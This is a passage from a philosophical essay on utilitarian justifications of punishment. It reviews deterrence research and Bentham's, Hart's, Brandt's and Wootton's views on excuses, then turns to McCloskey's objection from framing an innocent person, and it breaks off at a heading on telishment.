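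Other increases in severity had no detectable effect. Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal courts, which gave much longer sentences. Researchers found no apparent deterrence. In Florida, offenders face much harsher adult courts from their eighteenth birthday, but David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a tiny fall in offending at that age, which could easily have been chance. A survey found that young American men knew punishment became harsher at the age of majority. On average they thought the probability of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points at that age, yet there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

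More policing has had clearer effects. In an experiment in Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly chose some high-crime places to receive about twice as many patrols as others, and total crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Seven of nine evaluations of similar policing found significant reductions in crime, with little sign that crime had moved to nearby streets. In Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall is thought to have risen by half during terrorism alerts, and crime fell significantly. The alerts are useful evidence because they were unrelated to local crime rates.

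Nagin concludes from this that the certainty of being caught deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment. He thinks police prevent most crime simply by being there, so that a thief who sees an officer doesn't steal. Someone who is arrested may also lose friends or a job whatever the sentence, which would help explain why the risk of arrest matters so much. There is little evidence that making convictions or prison sentences more likely after an arrest has the same effect.

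Later research mostly supports this. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) attributes the effect of police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, mainly to deterrence, which lasted about 36 hours after mobile operations ended. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviews the literature and finds that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important factor in deterrence. Perception matters because people don't respond to a risk they don't know about.

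But severity sometimes matters a good deal. In 2006 Italy released many prisoners early, on condition that those who reoffended would serve the rest of their old sentence as well as the new one. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime, depending on when each had gone to prison. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009) used this difference to study deterrence in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*. According to a summary by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, each extra month left on the old sentence reduced the chance of a return to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, and a 10 per cent longer prospective sentence led to 7.4 per cent fewer convictions. These people had recently been in prison and faced a specific sentence if they reoffended, so they probably understood the threat better than most potential offenders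 do.

In the newest study, *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) compared drivers whom fixed cameras caught speeding shortly before and after Queensland, Australia, raised its penalties on 1 July 2022. The state increased its fines for speeding and, for drivers going 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, raised the demerit points from one to three. A driver with twelve points in three years can lose their licence. Both groups faced the new penalties if they sped again, so the comparison shows the effect of having received a heavier penalty the first time.

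Reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13 per cent, among drivers who received more points as well as a higher fine. There was no comparable fall among those who received only a higher fine. This suggests that the points mattered, but they may not explain the whole difference, because the first group's fine also rose more steeply. It more than doubled, from 183 to 431 Australian dollars, while the other fines in the study rose by about 40 to 70 per cent.

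Gauriot and Wisniewska also found a harmful side effect that is easy to overlook. Mobile cameras may photograph a car from behind, which makes it hard to prove who was driving. After the reform, more owners facing the extra points named someone else as the driver. Some of them were presumably lying, so the harsher penalty seems to have led some people to shift the blame onto others.

Severity may also have little effect because people do not know what the penalties are. A year after the Queensland reform, two thirds of surveyed drivers could not identify the new lowest speeding bracket. Bentham's warning about complicated penalties applies here, as does his point that a threat cannot deter people who have not heard of it.

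A threat also can't deter anyone if nothing unpleasant follows from being caught. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press 2025) criticises most research for neglecting how the certainty, severity and speed of punishment work together. Nagin describes a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay. He thinks that lengthening a short sentence can deter people, but that lengthening an already long one achieves little or nothing.

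The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* reports that prison may make people more likely to reoffend, and that there is no evidence that harsher prison conditions "chasten" them. The effect of prison may depend on the crime. According to the American Economic Association's *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (2026), Kristiina Huttunen and colleagues found that imprisoning people for fraud in Finland reduced their reoffending and also reduced misconduct among their coworkers.

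Long sentences keep people from committing crimes outside prison, but the Council on Criminal Justice's *Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety* (2024) notes that this benefit shrinks in the later years of a sentence because people commit fewer crimes as they age. Nagin cites an American study in which released prisoners aged 40 or over were 56 per cent less likely to be rearrested for a violent crime within three years than those aged 24 or under. He concludes that the case for lengthy sentences must rest on retribution. If he is right, a pure utilitarian should want most of them shortened and some of the savings spent on police.

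### Strong temptation

Bentham's first rule requires heavier penalties for crimes that people are strongly tempted to commit. Yet we often think that strong temptation makes someone less guilty. A father who steals food for his hungry children seems to deserve less punishment than a man who steals the same food for fun, though deterring the father would take a greater threat.

Bentham knew of this objection. He accepted that giving in to a strong temptation is weaker evidence of a bad character, and that this can be a reason to reduce the penalty. But he thought the penalty must never fall below the profit of the crime. If it did, it would leave the public unprotected and would be "cruelty even to the offender himself", who would suffer for nothing.

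Sverdlik (2019), in *Bentham on Temptation and Deterrence*, replies that Bentham wrongly assumes that the law must deter everyone who can be deterred. He also distinguishes the time before the crime, when a threat might have worked, from the time after it, when we have to decide what to do with someone the threat did not stop. Punishing that person may still produce the most happiness, because a penalty too small to deter the father, for instance, may deter many less desperate people.

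A numerical example shows why deterring everyone may be a mistake. Suppose thieves have a 50 per cent chance of going to jail. Ninety people would each gain 20 units from a theft, ten desperate people would each gain 100, and another ten act on impulse and will steal whatever the penalty is. A penalty just over 40 units deters the ninety, while one just over 200 also deters the desperate people.

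With the lower penalty, twenty people steal and ten go to jail, losing about 400 units in total. If each theft by a desperate person does 110 units of harm, those ten thefts add a net loss of 10 × (110 − 100) = 100, bringing the total to about 500. With the higher penalty, only the impulsive people steal, but five of them lose about 200 units each, or about 1,000 in total. The impulsive thefts do the same harm in both cases, so we can ignore it. The lower penalty is better, even though it fails to deter the desperate people, whom the higher penalty would deter.

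If each theft instead did 300 units of harm, the total for the lower penalty would be 400 + 10 × (300 − 100) = 2,400, and the higher penalty would be better. So Bentham may be right about serious crimes. A court that could reliably identify the desperate people might also give them a lower penalty than everyone else, but only if others did not learn to fake desperation.

The father's reduced guilt is not itself a reason for leniency in any of these calculations. Someone who thinks it is will find the utilitarian answer incomplete, even when it recommends the right sentence. We sympathise with the father because of what he wanted the food for, not simply because he was strongly tempted. An accountant who embezzles ten million pounds was probably more tempted than one who embezzles a thousand, and hardly anyone considers that an excuse. Bentham partly allows for the father's purpose when he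 treats a kind motive as evidence of a less dangerous character.

### Savage penalties for minor offences

Becker's model shows how utilitarian reasoning could lead to terrible penalties for small crimes. For example, it could justify catching one litterer in 10,000 and sending him to prison for ten years.

According to the evidence on deterrence, a second decade in prison adds much less to the threat than the first, though it may hurt as much. Suppose potential offenders give only half weight to every year after the tenth. If half of offenders go to prison for ten years, the average sentence per offence is five years, and it deters like five years. If a quarter go to prison for twenty years, the average is still five years, but it deters like 0.25 × (10 + 5) = 3.75 years. With the longer sentences, the government saves money on the police, but more people commit the crime and the total suffering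 in prison goes up.

Bentham's rules also give reasons not to punish lesser crimes too severely. If robbery and murder carry the same penalty, a robber has less reason to leave a witness alive. Ten years in prison for dropping a wrapper would break the rule against unnecessary punishment, because with any reasonable chance of detection, a much smaller penalty would outweigh the offender's gain. Such a sentence would also anger the public, which Bentham counts as a harm, and make innocent people worry about being wrongly convicted. And, as in Queensland, people facing a severe penalty would try harder to blame someone else.

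These are good reasons not to imprison litterers in any society we know of, but they all depend on the facts. Suppose a law threatened litterers with ten years in prison, everyone believed the threat, nobody littered again, and courts never made mistakes. No one would go to prison, and the only harm would be the slight inconvenience of finding a bin. A pure utilitarian would have to approve of this law if nothing milder worked as well. Many people would still object that the state has no right to threaten anyone with that sentence for dropping a wrapper.

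If someone littered despite a threat of ten years in prison, a utilitarian would have to decide whether to carry out the threat. Imprisoning the litterer would take away ten years of one person's freedom, while letting them go might weaken the threat and bring back a great deal of litter. In a large enough population, the total annoyance from the litter could outweigh the harm of ten years in prison. The utilitarian could then object that there must be a less harmful way to keep the streets clean, but not that the sentence was more than the litterer deserved.

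## Excuses: why a utilitarian would care about intention and sanity

A man who kills during a psychotic episode does as much harm as a man who kills for money, yet nearly everyone thinks courts should treat them differently. The usual explanation is that the psychotic man has an excuse, which removes or reduces his culpability without making the killing right. A pure utilitarian doesn't count a lack of guilt as a reason in itself to spare anyone, so they have to show that sparing him does more good than punishing him.

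### Threats that could not have worked

In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, Bentham argues that excuses apply to people whom the threat of punishment could not have influenced. Small children cannot yet take a distant penalty into account. Insane people have lost this ability, and drunk people lose it for a few hours. Other people respond to threats but don't realise that a threat applies to what they are doing. A hunter who fires at a movement in the bushes may know the penalty for killing a person, but it can't stop him if he thinks he is shooting a deer. Someone acting at gunpoint faces an evil at least as great as the legal penalty. And if a stronger man seizes your hand and pushes it into someone's face, no threat to you can stop it.

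Bentham concludes that punishing these people would cause suffering and prevent nothing. The common explanation in his day for excusing children, the insane and the drunk was that they have no "vicious will". He replies in a footnote that this matters only in so far as it implies that the threat of punishment could not have worked.

Bentham doesn't excuse everyone whom threats fail to deter. Some people care more about their reputation or religion than about any legal penalty. He thinks legislators should bear this in mind but not exempt such people, because the strength of these motives varies and courts have no practical way to measure it. He mentions the same difficulty of proof for infancy and drunkenness.

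### Hart's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, calls Bentham's account the "economy of threats" and argues that it confuses threatening people with punishing them. Threatening an insane man may be useless, but punishing him may still deter others who hear of it. Some people now risk committing crimes because they hope to plead insanity, accident or loss of consciousness if caught. Such pleas are hard to disprove and sometimes succeed when false. If the law accepted no excuses, these people might obey it. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, reports that Hart elsewhere called Bentham's inference a "spectacular non sequitur", and considers the objection decisive.

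The lawyer Glanville Williams had defended Bentham's conclusion on different grounds. He argued that scientific tests can separate mentally ill people from everyone else, so sane criminals cannot exploit the exemption and still face the same threat of punishment. This is a better argument than Bentham's because it takes the effect on others into account. But it depends on how good the tests are, and it helps less with a defendant who says the gun went off by accident.

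Hart accepts that a system with excuses may prevent crime with the least suffering, and denies only that this is obvious. The evidence on deterrence gives some support to the utilitarian case for excuses. Preventing false pleas by abolishing excuses would mainly make conviction more likely after an arrest, and Nagin found little evidence that this deters people in the way that a greater risk of being caught does. If it doesn't, punishing people who have genuine excuses would certainly cause suffering, for a doubtful benefit.

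Hart also thinks Bentham gives the wrong kind of reason for excuses. In Williams's version of the theory, a court asks about the defendant's state of mind only to find out whether excusing him would weaken the threat of punishment for other people. Hart thinks we value excuses because they protect the defendant from the demands of everyone else.

### Choosing whether the law touches you

Hart instead proposes a mixed theory, which justifies the institution of punishment by its effects but uses fairness to limit who may be punished. He separates the "general justifying aim" of punishment from its "distribution". As Gardner explains, Hart agrees with Bentham that the general aim is to reduce future wrongdoing and that a guilty person's suffering is always a cost. But he thinks this aim can't explain why courts should punish only people who broke the law without an excuse.

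Hart does not base this restriction on moral guilt, as a retributivist would. Teaching notes from Pomona College quote his example of a Nazi law against helping sick or destitute people of some racial group. Breaking such a law might be a moral duty, but Hart thinks punishing people who had not broken it would be a further injustice. Many ordinary offences, such as breaches of a state transport monopoly, also involve no obvious moral wrong. Hart thinks a court can fairly punish people who commit these offences if they acted voluntarily. In his later formulation, they must have had the normal capacities to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use them.

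Hart explains the value of this condition by comparing criminal law with the law of wills, contracts and marriages. A court may set aside a contract if one party signed it under threat, because the law of contract exists to give effect to people's choices. He thinks that criminal law with excuses is also a "choosing system", in which people can learn the penalties for breaking the law and decide for themselves whether to obey it.

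Hart identifies three benefits of allowing excuses. First, people can predict more reliably whether the law will punish them. Most of us can be fairly sure that we won't decide to assault anyone this year, but not that we won't bump into anyone, which Hart says could send us to jail if accidents were no excuse. Second, people's own choices do more to determine whether the law interferes with their lives. Third, those whom the law does punish have at least had some satisfaction from breaking it.

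The last benefit is the least convincing. Hart suggests that under repressive regimes we might be thankful if penalties fell only on people who got some satisfaction from knowingly breaking the law. In *Revisiting the Hart/Wootton debate on responsibility*, Matravers and Cocoru find this curious. They imagine a law punishing Jews in Nazi Germany who failed to register with the authorities, and say it is hard to be thankful that such a law spares those who forgot and punishes those who refused.

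Hart admits that excuses probably weaken deterrence, since criminals can fake them and juries can misjudge them. He thinks the protection excuses give is worth some loss of deterrence. He also limits his argument to legal systems that impose organised penalties, and does not think it would defend moral responsibility against a determinist. It therefore does not explain why the injured pedestrian should stop resenting a driver who turns out to have had a seizure.

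### What a utilitarian can take from Hart

Security, control over one's life and the satisfaction of planning ahead all contribute to well-being, so a utilitarian can count them all. In *Hart, Punishment and Excusing Conditions*, Mayr (2014) describes Hart as defending excuses within "a basically utilitarian justification of punishment" by appealing to individual freedom, not moral blame.

Suppose that courts in a country of a million people stopped accepting accident as an excuse for injuring someone. Closing off false pleas prevents 20 assaults that would each have done 100 units of harm, a benefit of 2,000. Courts also punish 10 people who really did hurt someone by accident, and each loses 50 units, a total of 500. These effects alone would favor the change, but everyone now also knows that stumbling on a crowded staircase could put them in prison. If this worry harms each person by only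 0.01 units, it adds 10,000 units of harm, and the change does far more harm than good. This is a better utilitarian argument for excuses than Bentham's because it does not assume that punishing people with excuses deters nobody.

This argument still makes the excuse depend on the size of the gains and losses. If people hardly noticed the change and lost only 0.001 units each, the total loss from worry would be 1,000, and abolishing the excuse would produce a net gain of 500 units. A utilitarian would then have to abolish it, while Hart would say that the 10 people had a claim to protection that the benefits to others do not cancel.

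Hart does not think this claim is absolute. According to Gardner, he accepts that it may sometimes be right to punish an innocent person, but thinks that we then sacrifice something different in kind from what we gain. For a utilitarian, we only give up some utility to get more, which Gardner compares to turning a little yoghurt into more of the same yoghurt. Gardner is not convinced that this refutes every utilitarian. Someone who accepts a rule as a reason for action can regret breaking it, even if the rule exists only to reduce suffering. But a pure act utilitarian does not treat rules this way, so Hart's point still applies to pure act utilitarianism.

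A utilitarian may do better than Hart in one respect. A thief who would otherwise starve gets little benefit from a system that lets him choose whether to obey. Hart concedes this and suggests that the law might add extreme poverty to its list of excuses. For a utilitarian, the same fact is also a reason to feed him.

### Brandt on excuses and motives

Richard Brandt, a rule utilitarian, judged acts by the best moral code for a society. He tried to explain excuses without appealing to any value besides utility. In *A utilitarian theory of excuses*, Brandt (1969) argues that people have an excuse for an otherwise objectionable act if that code would not condemn it. He infers that they have an excuse whenever the act does not show a defective trait of character.

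Under the best code, people would condemn others to strengthen motives such as concern for others' safety. If an act gives no sign that these motives are too weak, condemnation has nothing to correct. A hunter who carefully checks the bushes and still mistakes a person for a deer may care about human life as much as anyone.

*Character Judgments, Criminal Responsibility, and the Role of Excuses* (Mousourakis 2024) describes how Brandt later applied the idea to criminal law. People need only enough motivation to resist temptations that someone of ordinary resolve would resist. Causing harm intentionally shows a worse defect than causing it recklessly or negligently, so it calls for a heavier penalty. A reasonable mistake shows no defect, but an unreasonable one may show too little concern for other people. Someone who commits a lesser crime under an immediate threat of death has an excuse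 if a reasonably firm person would also have given in. But if he joined a violent gang knowing that its members might threaten him, his decision to join shows the defect.

The law determines which motives count as defects for this purpose, and Brandt recognised that the law may be bad. Under the Nazi law in Hart's example, a doctor who treated a patient of the wrong race would show a defect in the legal sense but not a moral one. Brandt thought reflective morality should correct such laws.

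Brandt's theory has a clear advantage over Bentham's, because whether the hunter has an excuse depends on what his act reveals about him, not on whether a threat could have influenced him or whether blaming him would work. But Hart's objection still applies to the choice of code. A code that punished some people despite their good motives might deter enough crime to produce more utility than Brandt's. Mousourakis reports the usual reply, that people would find out and lose confidence in the legal system. Mousourakis agrees that such people should not be punished, but thinks the reason is that punishing them would be unjust.

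### Wootton: treatment without guilt

For most serious crimes, English courts convict only if the defendant had *mens rea*, the state of mind that the crime requires, such as an intention to kill. In *Crime and the Criminal Law*, the social scientist and magistrate Barbara Wootton (1963) argues that if the law exists to prevent harm, *mens rea* has "got into the wrong place". The victim is dead whether the killer was malicious, careless or unlucky. She concludes that a conviction should show only that the defendant did the forbidden act. The court should then consider their state of mind, because preventing another deliberate murder takes different measures from preventing another accident.

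Wootton also thinks that nobody can tell who could have obeyed the law. She studied 199 English homicide cases in which the defence pleaded diminished responsibility, a plea that reduces murder to manslaughter if mental abnormality "substantially impaired" the killer's responsibility. At least two thirds of those who succeeded had a serious history of mental instability, compared with well under half of those who failed. Juries seemed to rely on this history, or on sympathy, as with a major who smothered his baby, who had Down's syndrome. The appeal judges in the case of Patrick Byrne, who killed a young woman at a Birmingham hostel, admitted that science could not show whether a killer had been unable to resist an impulse or had just given in.

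Wootton thinks no advance in medicine will let us tell whether someone could have acted otherwise, since nobody can experience another person's state of mind. But we can test predictions about treatment by seeing whether the person offends again. Without relying on determinism, she argues that courts can ignore the question of whether someone could have acted otherwise, and that prisons and hospitals can eventually merge into "places of safety".

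Matravers and Cocoru reconstruct Hart's replies. The law can consistently aim at prevention while punishing only people who had a fair opportunity to obey. Some crimes also make no sense without a mental element. If a woman stirs sugar into her husband's tea, believing it to be poison, only her intention makes the act attempted murder. Conviction also carries disgrace. Keeping that disgrace under Wootton's system would be unfair to people who could not help what they did, but losing it might weaken deterrence. Wootton considered this faith in the power of disgrace naive.

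The tea example is a serious problem for a purely preventive system, because the woman is dangerous but has done nothing harmful yet. A utilitarian could keep intention in the definition of attempts because it is good evidence of danger. But if danger is what matters, it is unclear why the court should wait for any act. According to Matravers and Cocoru, Wootton's later reasons for waiting were mainly practical. She thought that intervening earlier would create too much work, and that a crime is the best evidence that intervention is needed. Hart's reason was that people could no longer plan their lives if officials might detain them for a detectable tendency, and a utilitarian can also use this reason.

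Hart conceded more on insanity. He thought courtroom debates about whether a disordered person could have controlled himself were often unreal, and he doubted that juries understood them. He therefore proposed that courts consider mental abnormality only after conviction, but still consider intention and accident before it. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom objected that people whose illness left them unable to obey the law would bear the stigma of a conviction, whatever treatment followed.

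### Adulterated milk

In crimes of strict liability, it is no defence that the accused took proper care and had no way of knowing what was wrong. A dairy owner, for example, could be convicted of selling milk that a supplier had watered down. Bayliss's *Fault in the criminal law* cites Andrew Ashworth's figure that such crimes made up half of the 8,000 offences in England and Wales in 2000.

A threat can influence people before they make a mistake, so strict liability can do good even though Bentham's argument seems to excuse the owner, who did not know that the law applied to this milk. Suppose 100 dairies taking ordinary care sell 10 bad batches a year, each of which does 40 units of harm, or 400 in total. Strict liability leads each dairy to run an extra test, which burdens it by 1 unit, and the number of bad batches falls to 4. The total harm is now 280, made up of 100 from testing, 160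 from the remaining bad batches and perhaps 20 from the distress of owners who are still fined. This is less than 400, so strict liability does more good than harm.

A court could get much the same benefit by treating the extra test as part of proper care and excusing owners who do it. Strict liability is more useful when the dairies know better than the court which tests are worthwhile, or when carelessness is expensive to prove. Wootton welcomes strict liability because, on her view, a conviction only starts an inquiry into how to prevent the next bad batch. Hart thinks it sacrifices fairness to some other value, though the law may have to compromise. On Brandt's theory, a careful owner has shown no defective motive and should have an excuse, unless the best code makes an exception for trades like dairying.

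### An insane killer

A man kills his neighbour because he has a delusion that the neighbour is about to murder him. Bentham would not punish him to deter others like him, since no threat could have outweighed his fear. But a utilitarian may still want to confine him if he is dangerous. His suffering counts the same whether he is held in a prison or a hospital, so the utilitarian should choose whichever protects the public with the least harm to him.

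Brandt's theory explains the delusional man's excuse well, because an ordinary person who believed the same thing might also have killed in self-defence. The theory is less clear about Byrne, who had violent sexual desires that he found difficult or impossible to control. These look like a defect of motivation even if he could not resist them. Wootton avoids the difficulty by asking of both men only what would stop them from killing again. But her approach would release the delusional man almost at once if he recovered completely within a week, and might never release Byrne if he remained dangerous for life, though neither man may have been able to help what he did. Hart's fair-opportunity test gives both men a claim not to be punished, but the state would still need another justification for detaining Byrne.

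### A negligent parent

A father leaves his heart tablets on the kitchen table to answer the door, forgets about them, and comes back to find that his small daughter has swallowed a fatal dose. The threat of prison could not have stopped him from forgetting at that moment. It might have made him more careful in general, but it can add little to a loving parent's fear of losing a child. Prison would also take him away from any other children he has. A utilitarian should probably not punish him unless his conviction would make many other parents lock up their medicines and a public information campaign would not.

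An essay on the website Reducing Suffering applies the same test to blame. It recommends scolding a woman who accidentally overdoses her sick rabbit if scolding her would make her much more careful, but not if it would only make her depressed. As with Ruth and Owen, the usefulness of blame does not determine whether the father is culpable.

On Brandt's theory, the father's culpability depends on why he forgot. If he never took much trouble over his daughter's safety, the lapse shows a defect. If he was usually careful, it may show only that people forget things. Hart can hold him liable because he had the capacity and opportunity to put the tablets away. But Hart's three benefits do not apply well to him, since he did not choose to take a risk, could not have predicted his lapse and got no satisfaction from it. Wootton would convict him if the law forbade what he did, and might then find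 that he needed no treatment.

### Two drivers and one child

Two equally reckless drivers speed through the same red light a minute apart, and only one of them hits a child. Philosophers call this a case of moral luck, because people tend to blame that driver more, even though the difference between the two was outside their control.

Courts often respond in the same way. Wootton recalls a driver who knocked down an elderly man on a crossing. The police charged the driver with careless driving, but raised the charge to causing death by dangerous driving when the man died after an operation a month later. Matravers and Cocoru describe a caretaker in Sheffield who removed a broken window pane on the fourth floor and failed to board up the gap. A small girl fell through it and died, and in 2014 he received a four-year prison sentence. He would never have been prosecuted if nobody had fallen.

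On Brandt's theory the two drivers show the same defect and are equally blameworthy. On Wootton's approach they also get the same treatment if they are equally likely to do it again. Hart's theory supports punishing both, since both chose to run the light, but it gives less support for sentencing one more heavily. Matravers and Cocoru think that anyone who bases punishment on choice must explain why results should matter.

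Bentham's approach at first suggests the same penalty whether or not the driver hits the child, because the aim is to stop people from running red lights. Reducing Suffering gives two reasons why a consequentialist might still blame the driver who hits the child more. First, the collision is evidence that the driver didn't look. Suppose half of all drivers who run red lights look for pedestrians first and hit someone 2 times in 100, while the other half don't look and hit someone 10 times in 100. Then 10 out of every 12 drivers who hit someone didn't look. Second, a driver who has already entered the junction needs an incentive to brake, and the law doesn't provide one if the penalty is the same whatever happens next.

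If cameras show that both drivers looked equally carefully and braked equally hard, we learn nothing more about them from the collision. A utilitarian could still justify a general rule with heavier penalties for collisions, because drivers need an incentive to brake. But a utilitarian can also deter drivers by fining everyone who runs the light. If one run in 1,000 hits a child, a penalty of 1 unit for every run gives drivers the same expected penalty as 1,000 units for each collision. Given the evidence that people respond more to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the penalty, the small, regular fine will probably save more children.

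## Punishing the innocent: the objection and the utilitarian replies

The best-known objection to utilitarian theories of punishment concerns people who have done nothing wrong. The standard example comes from the philosopher H. J. McCloskey. As Smart retells it in his half of Smart and Williams, the sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. We can put the argument in steps.

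1. An act is right if no available alternative would produce more total well-being.
2. In some possible situation, framing and executing an innocent person would produce more well-being than any alternative.
3. So it would be right to frame and execute an innocent person in that situation.
4. But it would be wrong.
5. So premise 1 is false.

Premise 1 is just act utilitarianism, so an act utilitarian has to reject premise 2 or premise 4.

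### The risk of exposure

The obvious reply to premise 2 is that the truth might come out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that framing the man costs one life and saves ten. If people later discovered what the sheriff had done, they would lose so much trust in the courts that the harm would equal another 100 deaths. If p is the chance of exposure, the expected gain from framing him is

10 − 1 − 100p,

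which is positive only if p is below 9 per cent. A sheriff who faces a 5 per cent chance of exposure expects to save four lives on balance by framing him, while one who faces a 15 per cent chance expects to lose six.

The limit is lower if the sheriff isn't sure that there will be a riot. If the chance of a riot is only 50 per cent, framing the man saves an expected five lives instead of ten, and it does more good than harm only if the chance of exposure is below 4 per cent. Exposure may also be more likely than he thinks. In *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, Byas reports Kai Nielsen's argument that word would eventually get out, and that people would then stop trusting verdicts and mobs would learn that threats work. Even if the secret is kept, a mob that got the hanging it demanded may make threats again. If the riot is certain but giving in encourages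 later mobs to do harm equal to four deaths, the limit is 5 per cent.

A real sheriff could seldom be confident of staying below these limits, because he would probably need false witnesses and the murderer might confess. But McCloskey can change the story so that the sheriff has first-rate evidence that nobody will ever find out. With a 1 per cent chance of exposure, a certain riot and no later mobs, framing the man saves an expected eight lives, so under act utilitarianism the sheriff should do it.

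Bennett (2002), in *Punishment*, gives another reason why convicting innocent people usually does harm. The threat of punishment works only if people do better by obeying the law than by breaking it. Suppose thieves have a 30 per cent chance of going to prison and honest people have none. If the authorities start imprisoning 5 per cent of honest people, honesty lowers a person's chance of prison by 25 percentage points instead of 30, so there is less reason to be honest. This is a good argument against framing people regularly and openly. It doesn't apply to a single secret case, because potential criminals respond to what they believe, and they believe that the sheriff has hanged a murderer.

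### Do such cases ever arise?

Timothy Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, argues that McCloskey's examples against utilitarianism are often fanciful, which weakens them considerably. He also expects some conflict between utilitarianism and ordinary moral opinion, since a theory that always agreed with ordinary opinion could never criticise it.

McCloskey can answer that premise 2 only requires a possible case. If act utilitarianism is a theory of what makes acts right, it should hold in unlikely situations too. *The Problem of Punishing the Innocent* (2011), a blog post on Howard Simmons's book *Moral Desert*, questions whether ethical principles must pass a test this strict, given how outlandish some possibilities are and how few of them we can examine.

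Sprigge's reply works better as a doubt about premise 4 than about premise 2. What we know about sheriffs who frame people suggests that they are corrupt, that they make mistakes and that their victims' families suffer for years. McCloskey asks us to imagine that none of this matters here, but our sense that the act is wrong may still depend on it. This might explain some of our reaction, but it would explain all of it only if people stopped objecting once they fully accepted the story. Many still object, because of what the sheriff does to the man rather than the chance that it will go badly.

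The objection also applies to realistic choices, not only to imagined cases with mobs and perfectly kept secrets. When legislators decide how much evidence a court needs to convict someone, they also decide roughly how many innocent people will go to prison.

### The meaning of "punishment"

Some philosophers have replied that punishing an innocent person is impossible, because punishment is by definition a response to breaking the law. Byas attributes a version of this reply to Anthony Quinton. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* quotes Susan Dimock, who says that a penal system can "victimize" the innocent but not punish them. Hart allowed the phrase "punishing the innocent", but counted it as a secondary use of "punishing".

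Ordinary usage may not settle who is right. Flew (1954), in *The Justification of Punishment*, calls the word "punishment" vague because in several directions there is no sharp line at which we must stop using it. But even if Quinton is right about the word, his reply does not answer the argument, because the premises above refer to "framing and executing" and never mention punishment. Calling the act victimisation makes it no better for the innocent man who is hanged. Bennett sets the point aside as "purely verbal".

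The 2011 post considers a similar complaint that a utilitarian who thinks nobody deserves anything might make about the word "innocent": the idea of innocence comes from retributivism, so an objection that relies on it begs the question. But the sheriff's prisoner is innocent in the plain sense that he didn't commit the murder. Someone can think this is a reason not to hang him without believing that the real murderer deserves to hang.

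### A sheriff who would do it

Another reply grants that framing the man might do the most good, but says that we should not want officials who are prepared to do such things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) associates this reply with R. M. Hare, among others. On this view, cases in which framing someone is for the best are extremely rare and officials cannot be trusted to recognise them, so we will get better results if officials think of framing people as simply wrong.

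Suppose a sheriff faces twenty mobs over his career and each time frames an innocent person because he judges that this will save ten lives. He is right once, for a net gain of nine lives. The other nineteen times, the crowd would have gone home anyway, and an innocent person dies for nothing. The result is a net loss of ten lives (9 − 19 = −10). A sheriff who never considers framing anyone does better, even though he lets ten people die the one time the danger is real.

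This gives utilitarians a good reason to train sheriffs not to frame people and to dismiss those who do. It also explains some of our horror at framing. Smart says we would probably dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to frame someone, even if it was the right thing to do, because the same toughness would make him dangerous when he was tempted to do wrong. A utilitarian could consistently prefer to live among people who are too squeamish to frame anyone.

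But on the one occasion when the danger is real, act utilitarianism still implies that the squeamish sheriff acts wrongly. His refusal is what Parfit calls blameless wrongdoing, like Clare's choice to help her own child. Act utilitarians can even praise him for refusing, as Smart would praise the man who pulled Hitler out of the river. Critics such as McCloskey hold instead that the sheriff who refuses does the right thing.

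### Smart's reluctant acceptance

If none of these replies works, an act utilitarian can still reject premise 4 and accept that the sheriff should frame the man. McCloskey remarked that, as far as he knew, Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian "happy" to do this. Smart replied that he was not happy about the conclusion even in his most utilitarian moods, but he thought a consistent utilitarian had to accept it. He hoped such a case would never occur, and pointed out that a utilitarian can hope this too, since any injustice causes misery.

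Smart's argument for accepting the conclusion is partly about method. Most philosophers test a general principle by asking whether its implications in particular cases seem right. Smart was inclined instead to test his reactions to particular cases against the principle. When he first wrote about utilitarianism and the two conflicted, he tended to think "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". He believed that moral judgements express attitudes and do not report facts, unlike the observations that lead scientists to reject a theory. On this view, it isn't clear why a feeling about one sheriff should count for more than a general feeling of benevolence towards everyone.

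He saw a weakness in this argument, since upbringing may explain our approval of the general principle as much as our horror at the sheriff. By 1973 he admitted that McCloskey's example made him somewhat sympathetic to the other method. He suspected that no ethical theory could fit all our attitudes, or even one person's attitudes at different times.

His other argument is that the alternative is also very unpalatable, since hundreds of people die painfully if the sheriff refuses. Simmons similarly thinks that our intuitions about such extreme cases are much less robust than our intuitions about framing people in general, provided we really accept the story's account of the likely results. Nielsen goes further and asks whether it would be wrong to punish an innocent person if the universe would otherwise be destroyed.

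Elizabeth Anscombe was unwilling to weigh the two sides. Nelson quotes her remark that anyone who thinks it an open question whether to procure "the judicial execution of the innocent" has a corrupt mind. Her remark doesn't answer Smart, who had given reasons for treating the question as open.

A less absolute opponent can agree with Smart and Nielsen about cases involving hundreds of deaths, or the end of the universe, and still reject act utilitarianism. Such a person might think that only a catastrophe could outweigh the man's innocence as a reason not to kill him. This view differs from Smart's when the stakes are much lower. If nobody will ever find out and there are no other bad effects, act utilitarianism implies that the sheriff should frame one man to save two, or even to save one other who has slightly more happiness ahead of him. Smart's appeal to hundreds of painful deaths does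 not make these conclusions easier to accept.

### Telishment

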